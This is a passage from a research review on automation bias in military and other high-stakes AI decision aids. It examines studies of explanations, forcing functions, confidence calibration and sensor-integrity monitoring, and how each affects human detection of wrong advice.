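However, the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, but five rounds give only a rough measure of a person's skill. Some of the cadets' advantage may therefore come from knowing the answer rather than from judging the adviser better.

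The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues define it as rejecting correct advice, and say they looked at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, about four-ninths of them with AI advice, which gives about 524 trials, and the analysis has 516. It therefore seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as averse. This may largely explain why both groups appeared far more prone to aversion than to automation bias.

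Neither group treated AI advice very differently from a human analyst's, so the experiment may have measured deference to advice in general. That is still a concern in a military chain, because an officer who would question a chatbot's report no more than an analyst's gains little from learning which of them produced it.

The study has other limits. The experimenters surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so they could not make omission errors. Results from cadets looking at still pictures also may not apply to officers at war.

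The 702 members of the public came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults. Kahn and colleagues describe a pattern among these adults like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding. In their account, complete novices tend to be wary of AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know more judge it better.

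There is less evidence for the expert end of that curve, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. The newer study found no significant effect of AI background on following wrong advice, but it tested for a steady rise or fall, and a rise followed by a fall could cancel out. The two studies are therefore compatible, but together they don't show whether AI education, military training or skill at the task protected the cadets.

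In an Australian experiment, Dobos and colleagues found no sign that AI labels, right or wrong, influenced officer trainees. They showed 81 trainees 12 short films each and asked them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels, sometimes wrong, that imitated those of an AI vision system. A study of this size could miss a modest effect, but the researchers suggest that participants trusted their own eyes. The trainees could see the person and the object in the person's hand, whereas the officers who read about the Chinese ship could not see its cargo.

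### Correcting the wrong adviser

After a failure, people need to work out which part of the chain caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with 26 video-game players. Each commanded five aircraft in a simulated naval battle lasting up to seven minutes. Once a minute, the player decided how many aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack.

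Each decision affected the next, so a bad result could have several causes. The defence adviser tended to launch aircraft immediately and in batches, but players scored better when they launched them later and more gradually. The timing of the attack mattered less, so after a bad game, players who had followed the advisers should mainly have reconsidered their defence.

Many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack, a change that was less common after good games. After heavy losses, players also tended to adopt more cautious strategies overall (*p* = 0.043), although many would have done better with a less cautious defence. Milder losses had no significant effect of this kind.

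Players corrected a decision that had contributed little to the loss, which Parakh and Feigh call biased error attribution. They inferred this from changes in strategy, but a player might hold back aircraft for reasons other than blaming the attack adviser. The screen also showed running scores, so feedback was not entirely delayed. With 26 players and six games each, some comparisons rest on very few changes of strategy.

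If the finding holds, a bad experience may make people careful about the wrong thing. After the Chinese-ship incident, for example, a command could ban the chatbot but still let analysts circulate reports without disclosing how they reached their conclusions.

### The case for speed and the case against it

Supporters of military AI can point to large savings in time and staff. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps to find and identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. During the Iran war, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days.

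Speed can also have moral value. Dobos and colleagues describe the optimists' argument that AI can help soldiers tell combatants from civilians, and that forces able to keep up with a fast war are more likely to fight it lawfully. Slow or exhausted human staff also make mistakes, so perfect human judgement is the wrong standard for AI aids.

Critics reply that people may take less care if they can blame the machine, and may lose the capacity for moral judgement if they seldom exercise it. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes the Fudan University scholar Shen Yi on the risk of putting speed before verification. China has an interest in criticising the US military, but American sources made much the same complaint to CNN.

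Some of the critics' evidence is weaker than it first appeared. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that generates potential targets in Gaza, had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, telling operators to be more sceptical would not address the main problem.

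The figures for Maven measure speed and staffing, not how many of its targets were wrong. A smaller staff means fewer people who might notice a mistake. If twenty people divided the approval of 1,000 targets among them over a twelve-hour day, each would have about 14 minutes per target, without breaks or other work.

Staff could check the evidence properly and still keep much of the benefit of speed. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to prepare a boarding from ten hours to ten minutes. Spending another 20 minutes on the original manifest and intercepts would bring the total to half an hour, which is still 20 times faster. In those 20 minutes, a cargo ship making 15 knots would travel five nautical miles. A Patriot crew facing a real ballistic missile does not have 20 minutes, so most of the checking has to happen beforehand, when the Army tests the classifier and decides which mode the crew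 should use.

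## Explanations fitted to the situation

Staff ashore may have 20 minutes to examine the evidence before a boarding, but the officer on a patrol ship has to judge one label after another, with only a moment for each. An explanation could shorten the officer's check by pointing to the evidence most likely to show that a label is wrong.

An explanation has to expose any mismatch between the aid's reasons and the facts at hand. The aid labelled the coaster "unidentified" because the nearest broadcast lay two miles from the echo. The officer can't test the label alone, but can test that reason by radioing the vessel that sent the broadcast.

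### An unhelpful explanation and a helpful one

Many explanation tools calculate feature importance, meaning how much each input contributed to a particular output. On the patrol ship, such a tool might display:

> Unidentified, 91%. Distance to nearest broadcast +0.52; speed +0.14; size of echo +0.08.

This explanation could describe the calculation accurately and still not help. It shows that the distance mattered, but not that the distance depends on the ship's own satellite position, which is wrong.

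An account of the task context describes the situation itself, such as the weather or recent reports of interference, so that operators can form their own view of it. A statement of failure conditions lists the circumstances in which the aid tends to be wrong. A context-sensitive explanation can combine both with the reason for the label:

> The echo is unidentified because no vessel is broadcasting within half a mile of it. A coaster is broadcasting from two miles west of the echo, on the same course and at the same speed. The echo and the coaster would match if this ship's satellite position were two miles too far east. Labels are unreliable when that position is false. The last independent fix was at 21:40.

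The matching course and speed are useful clues because a constant error in position leaves both unchanged. The officer can now test a specific suspicion with a radio call or a radar range from a headland.

An explanation is evidence of whether a label is correct only if it tends to look different when the label is wrong. Suppose 1% of the aid's labels are wrong, and a plausible list of factors comes with 95% of correct labels and 90% of wrong ones. Reading a plausible list should barely reassure the officer, because it lowers the chance of an error only from 1% to 0.95%. Suppose the fuller explanation reveals a conflict with the facts for 80% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones. Seeing a conflict would then raise the chance of an error from 1% to 14%.

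Even the fuller explanation depends on designers having foreseen that the ship's position might be false. It also works less well against uniform spoofing, because the coaster's broadcast would then have matched its echo and there would have been no conflict to show. Only the time of the last independent fix would have given the officer a reason to check.

### Task context on a simulated Mars mission

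*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared shared task context with algorithmic explanation. In the study, 180 online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe along a proposed path or abort. Six charts described the path, including its speed and heating. Participants made a first decision, saw an AI's recommendation, then made a final decision. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather.

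The control group received no further help. The context group first viewed three screens on satellite positioning, the weather and the expected angle of entry, and judged whether conditions were safe enough to attempt a landing. They then saw the AI's own judgement of the conditions, which was always correct. The explanation group instead received one sentence with each recommendation, citing two or three of the charts as its basis. When the AI was wrong, the sentence cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation, so an attentive reader had a chance of catching the error. A fourth group received both context and explanations.

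Final agreement with the AI did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.11). Participants made the right final decision about 70% of the time without help and about 80% of the time with context, explanations or both. But those given only explanations changed their decisions to match the AI's slightly more often than those who saw the context. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context reduced over-reliance and helped people identify the conditions in which the AI failed.

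The evidence on over-reliance is weaker than the evidence that performance was similar. The measure counts every change towards the AI's recommendation, including changes from a wrong decision to a right one. The statistical test covers all four groups at once, so it does not isolate the difference between context and explanation. The reported *p*-value is below 0.0001, but the reported *F* of 3.47 implies about 0.02. The context data came from earlier experiments, so differences between the people recruited each time may have contributed to the result.

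The participants had to work out for themselves that the weather caused the failures, using ten scenarios in which an AI with this record would fail about four times. An operator whose aid fails once in 1,000 outputs would rarely see enough failures to find the pattern, so stating the failure conditions directly should be more valuable to that operator than to the participants.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes two similar findings. Dikmen and Burns found that giving non-experts knowledge of the subject made them rely less on wrong AI predictions. Kupfer and colleagues found that warning people about possible AI errors made them check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, whereas emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect. However, a list of failure conditions could make operators relax when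 none seems to apply, and an adversary will look for one that the designers left out.

### True reasons for a wrong answer

An explanation can be true, relevant and easy to read without exposing an error. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, using a simplified naval task that resembled watching a radar screen. They analysed data from 126 people with no naval experience. Each participant steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship was either hunting the participant's ship by closing in or shadowing it by copying its movements. The participant had to find the hostile ship and say which it was doing.

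After five moves, an aid began to highlight the most likely suspect. Half of the participants also saw the reason, for example that Ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of their last 15 moves. The aid alone was 87% accurate, and participants using it were right 75% of the time, well above their unaided performance. Adding the reason did not significantly change their accuracy. Participants who saw the reason trusted the aid more, with a rating of 5.49 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.03 for those who did not. When the aid was wrong, participants followed it 74% of the time with the reason and 68% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

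Participants did seem to read the explanation at first, since they spent 2.3 seconds on the move when it appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. Patton and colleagues suggest that it may have added little to what participants could already see, since those who picked the right ship also identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. The task may also have left them too little working memory to use the text, which was below the moving ships and took some effort to consult.

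Another possible reason is a weakness in the aid, which counted how often each ship moved as a hostile ship would have. If a participant happened to travel in the same direction as a harmless patrolling ship, the count for that ship went up, and the explanation gave an accurate count in support of a wrong conclusion. An explanation that stated this failure condition might have worked better, such as "You have moved only west, and so has this ship. Turn north to see whether it follows." This would have given the participant an easy test, because a harmless ship would probably not have followed the turn.

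Explanations had clearer benefits in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025). Thirty people diagnosed anomalies with Daphne, an AI agent for spacecraft, in one session with explanations and one without. The experimenters assigned each person a version of the agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Participants performed better with explanations on measures covering correct diagnoses and the time taken. They also reported more trust and confidence and better situation awareness.

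That is encouraging for detection delay, although diagnosis begins only after someone has noticed a problem. Less encouragingly, the agent's accuracy significantly affected performance but not trust. If people trust an inaccurate agent about as much as an accurate one, an explanation that raises trust in both could do harm. But the experiment divided only thirty people among three levels of accuracy, so it could easily have missed an effect on trust.

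### Chat and dashboard explanations of drone intrusions

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting the same explanations. The researchers recruited 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning, though not necessarily of operating drones, and divided them into three equal groups. Participants reviewed 20 alerts from a system that looks for cyberattacks on drone networks. The researchers chose the alerts so that the system was right about 14 and wrong about six, and made sure that its displayed confidence did not indicate which alerts were correct.

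The control group saw only the system's verdict. The dashboard group could also open displays of feature importance, general trends and the changes that would have altered the verdict, and could test their own changes. The third group asked questions in a chat window, where a language model ran the same tools and summarised the results in prose. Everyone gave an answer before and after using their interface.

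| Average per participant | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switched from a wrong answer when the system was right | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kept a right answer when the system was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The chat group's score in the last row is less encouraging than it looks. The system was right about 70% of the alerts, so someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70, almost the same as the chat group.

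The third row shows that participants who started with the right answer usually abandoned it after using the chat interface if the system disagreed. This is close to strong automation bias, though the row covers only cases where the system was wrong and the participant was initially right, at most six per person.

If we assume that participants simply accepted or rejected each verdict, we can roughly estimate from the overall figures how many of the six wrong verdicts they accepted. Participants would have accepted about 4.2 on average in the control and dashboard groups and about 4.8 in the chat group. Both interfaces would have raised the number of correct verdicts accepted from about 10.6 to 13.0 out of 14. On this estimate, both interfaces helped people accept good advice, but the chat interface also led them to accept more bad advice overall.

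That difference between dashboard and chat is small for groups of 19. Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences across all three groups but did not compare the two interfaces directly. Some of their test statistics look too large for the spread of scores they report, so it is safer to rely on the averages than on the *p*-values. Participants also reviewed the alerts after the event, which is easier than reviewing them during an attack.

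Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers make advice easier to accept. A dashboard user has to open several displays and piece them together, and may notice that one does not fit. A chat user receives a single coherent account from the language model, in which doubts are less visible unless the designers add them. The dashboard's packet logs and raw telemetry may also have encouraged people to look at the data. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not show what participants inspected. Participants rated the chat interface slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), while their ratings of their own understanding differed less (3.78 against 3.68).

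### Why explanations can backfire, and when they help

An explanation might therefore make wrong advice more persuasive. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make users more accepting of a system but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one study they describe, heatmaps showing where an AI had found signs of cancer helped radiologists only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the radiologists tended to over-diagnose, probably because they focused on the highlighted areas. The overall differences between groups were not significant, however.

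Explanations can cause problems by giving too much detail or too little. Romeo and Conti cite one study in which complex explanations added to people's mental load and another in which very simple ones made people more vulnerable to wrong advice. Their review excluded conference papers, where much research on human–computer interaction appears, so its record of successes and failures is incomplete.

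*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of simulated medical triage with 263 civilians, found that explanations affected trust most when participants already agreed with the AI. The study did not measure whether participants detected errors. But if explanations mainly strengthen existing agreement, they will do little to correct an officer who has already accepted a false label.

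Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that many explanations fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task alone. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

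One experiment used mazes, each with four possible exits. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and for some participants it also highlighted the path it had taken. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so these participants could find the error by following the path and looking for a crossing, without solving the maze.

In the first of five experiments, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance on the AI in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit in medium-sized mazes too, but found none. In the later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and also fell when participants earned more for correct answers.

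The earlier rule for when to check, which weighs the expected loss from an error against the effort of checking, helps reconcile the two sides. With the same figures, an aid that is wrong once in 1,000 outputs was not worth checking when the effort was 0.5, but it becomes worth checking if an explanation cuts the effort to 0.05. However, an explanation can also lower the operator's estimate of how often the aid is wrong. If the aid is wrong once in 100 outputs but a fluent explanation persuades the operator that it is wrong once in 500, the expected loss seems to fall from 1 to 0.2. If the effort of checking is still 0.5, the operator will stop checking even though it is still worthwhile.

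The reply from Vasconcelos and colleagues seems right within its limits, but their explanations had an unusual advantage, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake that anyone could recognise. The reason given in the ship-detection task was also quick to read, but a count that arises by coincidence looks the same as one that indicates hostility. A quick check is therefore not enough if it does not separate right answers from wrong ones. On the patrol ship, the suggestion to compare the satellite position with a headland is most similar to the line through the wall, because a false position produces a discrepancy that the officer can see.

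### Designs that demand a judgement

If people tend not to use explanations, designers can add cognitive forcing functions, which make it harder to accept an output without thinking. Romeo and Conti report that Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these, which made people ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. Taken together, they reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. But people preferred the ordinary explanations, which took less effort, so a designer who relied on user ratings might choose the less effective design.

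Romeo and Conti write that forcing functions and ordinary explanations performed similarly when the AI was right, while Vasconcelos and colleagues write that forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice. Such a reduction could determine whether forcing is worth using. If a forced pause prevents five commission errors in 100 outputs but leads people to reject six correct outputs, they are worse off unless the commission errors do more harm.

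Asking people for their own answer first has other drawbacks. In a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, also in the review, some people who answered first clung to their own judgement, while others trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them. Showing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall but made its errors more influential.

Reflection machines, which Haselager and colleagues proposed for medicine, ask the operator questions instead of supplying another answer. On the patrol ship, one might ask, "What evidence for this label does not depend on our satellite position?" Jovchevski and colleagues argue that operators are less likely to defer to such a tool because it does not present facts as settled. They concede that people may come to answer its questions as a formality. They suggest varying the questions according to what the operator writes, but an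 officer with other contacts to watch may not have time to write much.

Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed defeaters, which are built-in signals that give the operator a reason to doubt an output. They distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater challenges the data or method behind the output, as a warning of nearby GNSS interference would. A rebutting defeater supplies evidence for a different conclusion, such as the coaster's broadcast with the same course and speed as the echo.

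Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to automation bias because they show the operator the contradictory evidence. That makes sense for an ordinary error, but under a thorough deception the aid may have no evidence for the true conclusion. An undercutting defeater can still warn that the source is doubtful. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many warnings of either kind could overload operators or teach them to dismiss the warnings. Their case for both tools is philosophical, so it does not show how much either would reduce errors at sea.

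All these designs take time. If the patrol ship's aid imposed a 30-second pause on each of 40 labels, one round of contacts would take 20 minutes. If it paused only on recommendations to intercept, of which there might be two, the pauses would take one minute. A ship making 15 knots travels about 230 metres in 30 seconds, so there is usually time for such a pause before an interception. For a Patriot crew with 40 seconds to stop a ballistic missile, even a 10-second pause would use a quarter of the time. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines do not suit decisions that people must make within seconds, and suggest using them at stages of an operation that leave time to think.

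Requiring the officer to pause only for serious recommendations leaves a gap that an adversary can exploit. If the classifier labels a hostile uncrewed boat "fishing", the aid recommends nothing, so the officer never has to pause. Explanations that accompany only labels and alerts have the same gap. While the patrol ship's position was drifting and the depths disagreed with the chart, the aid raised no alert, so the officer had no output to question.

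## Showing how uncertain the aid is

An aid can display its uncertainty continuously, even when it has no label or alert to explain. As spoofing shifted the patrol ship's satellite position east, an indicator could have shown the growing gap between that position and the one calculated from the compass and speed log. A current could have caused the same gap, but the officer could have questioned it before the first wrong label appeared.

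Showing uncertainty helps only if the aid estimates how likely it is to be wrong, its designers adjust that estimate to match the aid's record, the display shows it, and the operator acts differently because of it. A correct warning can still go unused. The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* correctly marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read the marker and the officers did not notice the letters showing this on the receiver.

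### What the aid can be uncertain about

An aid needs separate signals for three problems that can make it go wrong: noisy data, input unlike anything in its training data, and a sensor that has begun to supply false readings.

| Problem | On the patrol ship | Suitable signal | How the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the data | Rain blurs the echo of a small boat | A probability or a margin of error | The noise is worse than it was in testing |
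| Unfamiliar input | The camera picks up a kind of boat absent from the training images | A measure of how closely the image resembles the training images | The new boat looks much like a familiar one |
| Loss of sensor integrity | Spoofing shifts the satellite position | A comparison between sources that should agree | The attack shifts all the sources alike |

Noise is the easiest source of uncertainty to express as a probability, because the aid can draw on thousands of blurred echoes it has already processed. It has no past examples of a new kind of boat, and a spoofed position may be no noisier than a genuine one. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (2022), a survey of research on trust in automated agents, therefore recommends measuring how unfamiliar an input is and weighing that against the aid's confidence. A high confidence figure is useless if the input probably lies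 outside the training data, as with the uncrewed boat that the aid labelled "fishing, 98%".

Ordinary confidence scores fall on unfamiliar input, but not enough. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on new subtypes of categories they had been trained on, which is comparable to showing a decision aid a new design of fishing boat. It compared the results with those for blurred or otherwise damaged images, choosing the amount of damage so that accuracy fell equally in both cases. Confidence dropped by an average of 17.3 percentage points on the damaged images but only 9.9 on the new subtypes. The smaller drop is a problem for operators because they can see for themselves that an image is blurred but may have no reason to doubt a sharp picture of an unfamiliar boat.

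### Calibration, and how an attack breaks it

An aid is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its outputs that prove correct. For example, about 60% of the labels it displays at 60% confidence are right. The earlier rule for when to check requires *p*, the chance of an error, and a calibrated display would give the officer an estimate of it.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, calculate it by sorting outputs into groups with similar stated confidence:

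ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |average confidence in group *b* − accuracy in group *b*|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in group *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose an aid gives 60 labels at 90% confidence, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 labels at 60% confidence, of which 28 (70%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so stated confidence misses actual accuracy by an average of seven percentage points. The result depends partly on how the researcher draws the groups.

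A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a confidence display useful. An aid that is right 75% of the time and displays 75% beside every label has an ECE of zero, but the display does not help the officer choose which labels to check.

Calibration also holds only for the conditions in which someone measured it. Suppose an aid displays 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time on clean input. An adversary then corrupts 30% of cases, and the aid is right on only 20% of those. Its accuracy is now

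0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69,

or 69%, while the display still shows 90%. The ECE has risen from zero to 0.21, and the chance that a label is wrong has risen from 10% to 31%.

Changing the display to 69% would restore calibration but barely help the officer, who needs to know which cases the adversary has corrupted. No single percentage can show that, and 69% would be too low for every clean case and far too high for every corrupted one.

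Tests on real models show the same kind of failure. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) attacked a detector of AI-generated images by altering a band at the top or bottom of each picture. The ECE rose from 0.167 to about 0.25, and one attack raised the share of fake images that passed as real from 1% to 36%. Calibration can also fail without an attack. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE above 0.55 for uncorrected models trained on ordinary images and tested on sketches. The paper's correction often brought this below 0.15, which is still a large error.

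One explanation is that image classifiers use fine visual detail as a shortcut, and a change of conditions alters that detail most. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) filtered out some of this detail during training, which cut a related measure of calibration error by 40% on one set of medical images. But no correction seems to remove the problem. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error rose steadily with the severity of image damage for every method tested. Buying a specialised model does not guarantee better calibration either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that models pretrained on satellite and other Earth-observation images had a larger average calibration error than general-purpose ones in all 15 combinations of damage type and severity.

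The aid's confidence can also be wrong when every image is clean and familiar, if the mix of cases has changed. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) explains that a classifier's probabilities remain biased towards the mix in its training data. Suppose 2% of the boats in the training data were hostile, but 20% are hostile in the waters the ship has just entered. The odds that any boat is hostile have risen from 2:98 to 20:80, a factor of 12.25. If the aid displays a 10% chance that a boat is hostile, the odds of 1:9 should become 12.25:9, a probability of 58%. Designers can correct for this if they can estimate the new mix, which existing methods can do without the true labels.

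### Monitors for sensors and unfamiliar input

A separate monitor might distinguish clean cases from corrupted ones if confidence scores can't. Satellite receivers have long used one, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver must measure its distance from four satellites to calculate its position and correct its own clock, so any further satellite provides a check. *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024) explains that RAIM compares the measured distances with their expected values and uses redundant combinations of satellites to calculate alternative positions.

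*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes two main forms of receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Residual-based RAIM tests whether the differences between measured and expected distances are too large to be noise. Solution-separation RAIM leaves out particular satellites, on the assumption that they are faulty, and compares the positions calculated from the rest. For example, if one of six measured distances is wrong by 500 metres, a set of five will be consistent only if it excludes the wrong one.

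An attacker who falsifies all six distances consistently can defeat both forms. If all the distances fit a point two miles east of the ship, every combination of satellites gives that point, so the monitor detects no error. Using a second satellite system, such as Galileo alongside GPS, forces the attacker to falsify both. Receivers can also compare the position with data from motion sensors, mobile-phone masts or Wi-Fi. *Extending RAIM* assumes that an attacker may run false masts and Wi-Fi stations too, but treats on-board motion sensors as trustworthy unless the attacker has hacked the vehicle. But motion sensors build up errors, so a monitor has to allow for some disagreement, and a false position that drifts slowly enough could stay within that allowance.

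For a classifier, the equivalent is a detector of unfamiliar or manipulated input. *AEGIS* (2026) uses a model that estimates both which label is most likely and how much evidence it has for each label. Manipulated images consistently raised the model's uncertainty, so high uncertainty could serve as a warning. But *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cautions that detectors that appear effective against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows how they work. A fair test therefore needs an attacker who tries to fool both the detector and the classifier.

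Suppose that, in the same 30% attack, a detector flags 80% of corrupted cases and 5% of clean ones, and that within each group the flagged cases are no harder than the others. Only 29% of the flagged labels are right, compared with 84% of the unflagged ones, so the flags show the officer which labels to check. If the attacker adapts and the detector now flags only 10% of corrupted cases, the accuracy of unflagged labels falls to 70%, which is hardly better than with no detector. An officer who has learned to trust unflagged labels will still be less careful with them than one who never had a detector.

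### Confidence stated by language models

Users of many commercial language models can't see the probabilities inside the model. To judge how uncertain an answer is, they have to prompt the model for a confidence rating or put the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. Prompting for a rating is quicker because it takes only one answer.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each model for an answer and the probability that it was right. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning, and others asked for an exact word from a book. A fourth group was practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

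The main measure for comparing the models was the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's more recent models. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

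The Brier score behind that last result reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a poor score doesn't by itself show poor calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.21. But a perfectly calibrated model can't score above 0.25 on average, so Flash-Lite must have been badly calibrated. Its answers clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

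These results are encouraging for the best models, and newer versions now exist. But nobody was trying to deceive the models, and choosing among four fixed answers is much simpler than deciding what a ship is carrying. We can't tell from this test whether an analyst who asked the chatbot how confident it was about the Chinese ship's cargo would have received a useful warning or a reassuring 95%.

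*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites training on people's preferences as a possible reason for models' overconfidence, because people prefer answers that sound certain. The paper also argues that measuring calibration is often not enough to judge the risk of over-reliance, because the risk depends on what people do with the confidence they see.

### What operators do with the signal

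The best-known evidence for showing an aid's confidence comes from pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Sarter and Schroeder had already found in an icing experiment, reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, that pilots whose aid was wrong did worse than pilots with no aid.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would do better if they could see how confident the aid was. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence continually updated. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely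 to reverse their first response when it did not work, and an early correction can prevent a commission error from becoming an accident.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found no such benefit. They gave 131 students 200 missions each, and for every mission an aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The aid was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also displayed whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the experimenters explained meant 90% and 60%. All the students did half of their missions with a more transparent display, which showed how the aid had scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it.

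The more transparent display made students better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and they also decided faster and reported less workload. But their judgment improved almost entirely because they accepted more correct advice. In the group that saw confidence information, acceptance of correct advice rose from 87% to 91%, while rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72% to 73%. The display therefore reduced disuse of the aid but did little to reduce automation bias.

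Confidence information had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although the students clearly used it.

| Confidence shown | Aid correct | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Students correct (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 90% | 91% | 64% | 88% |
| Somewhat confident | 60% | 87% | 74% | 82% |

The last column weights the two rates by how often the aid was right. Judging by these weighted rates, confidence information had little room to help. A student who accepted every highly confident recommendation would have been right on 90% of those missions instead of 88%. Those missions made up half of the total, so the overall gain would have been about one percentage point. The students also had no other task on which to use the time they saved on confident recommendations.

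The pilots' signal was much more informative. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, McGuirl and Sarter's aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence, but only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Because there were only two options, pilots could be right 75% of the time in low-confidence cases by always rejecting the aid's advice. Many reported using this strategy, although it meant rejecting low-confidence advice even when it was correct, which is algorithm aversion. If the students had rejected all the "somewhat confident" advice, they would have been right on only 40% of those missions.

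In a third experiment, reported in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) returned to Daphne, the spacecraft agent whose explanations had improved performance in their earlier study. Participants saw likelihoods in words in one session and as numbers with detailed justifications in the other. In each session, half of the anomalies had a clear diagnosis and half did not. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but numbers with justifications were particularly effective at improving performance in those cases.

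This seems to contradict the uncrewed vehicle result, where students gained nothing extra from having transparency and confidence information together. But Dutta and colleagues changed two things at once, so the justifications may have produced the whole benefit. Their participants also had to choose among possible diagnoses, and a justification can help by showing which symptoms support each one. A label such as "somewhat confident" did not show the students where the aid might have gone wrong. The experimenters had also assigned the confidence levels at random among the correct and incorrect recommendations, so a low level did not even mean that the mission was hard.

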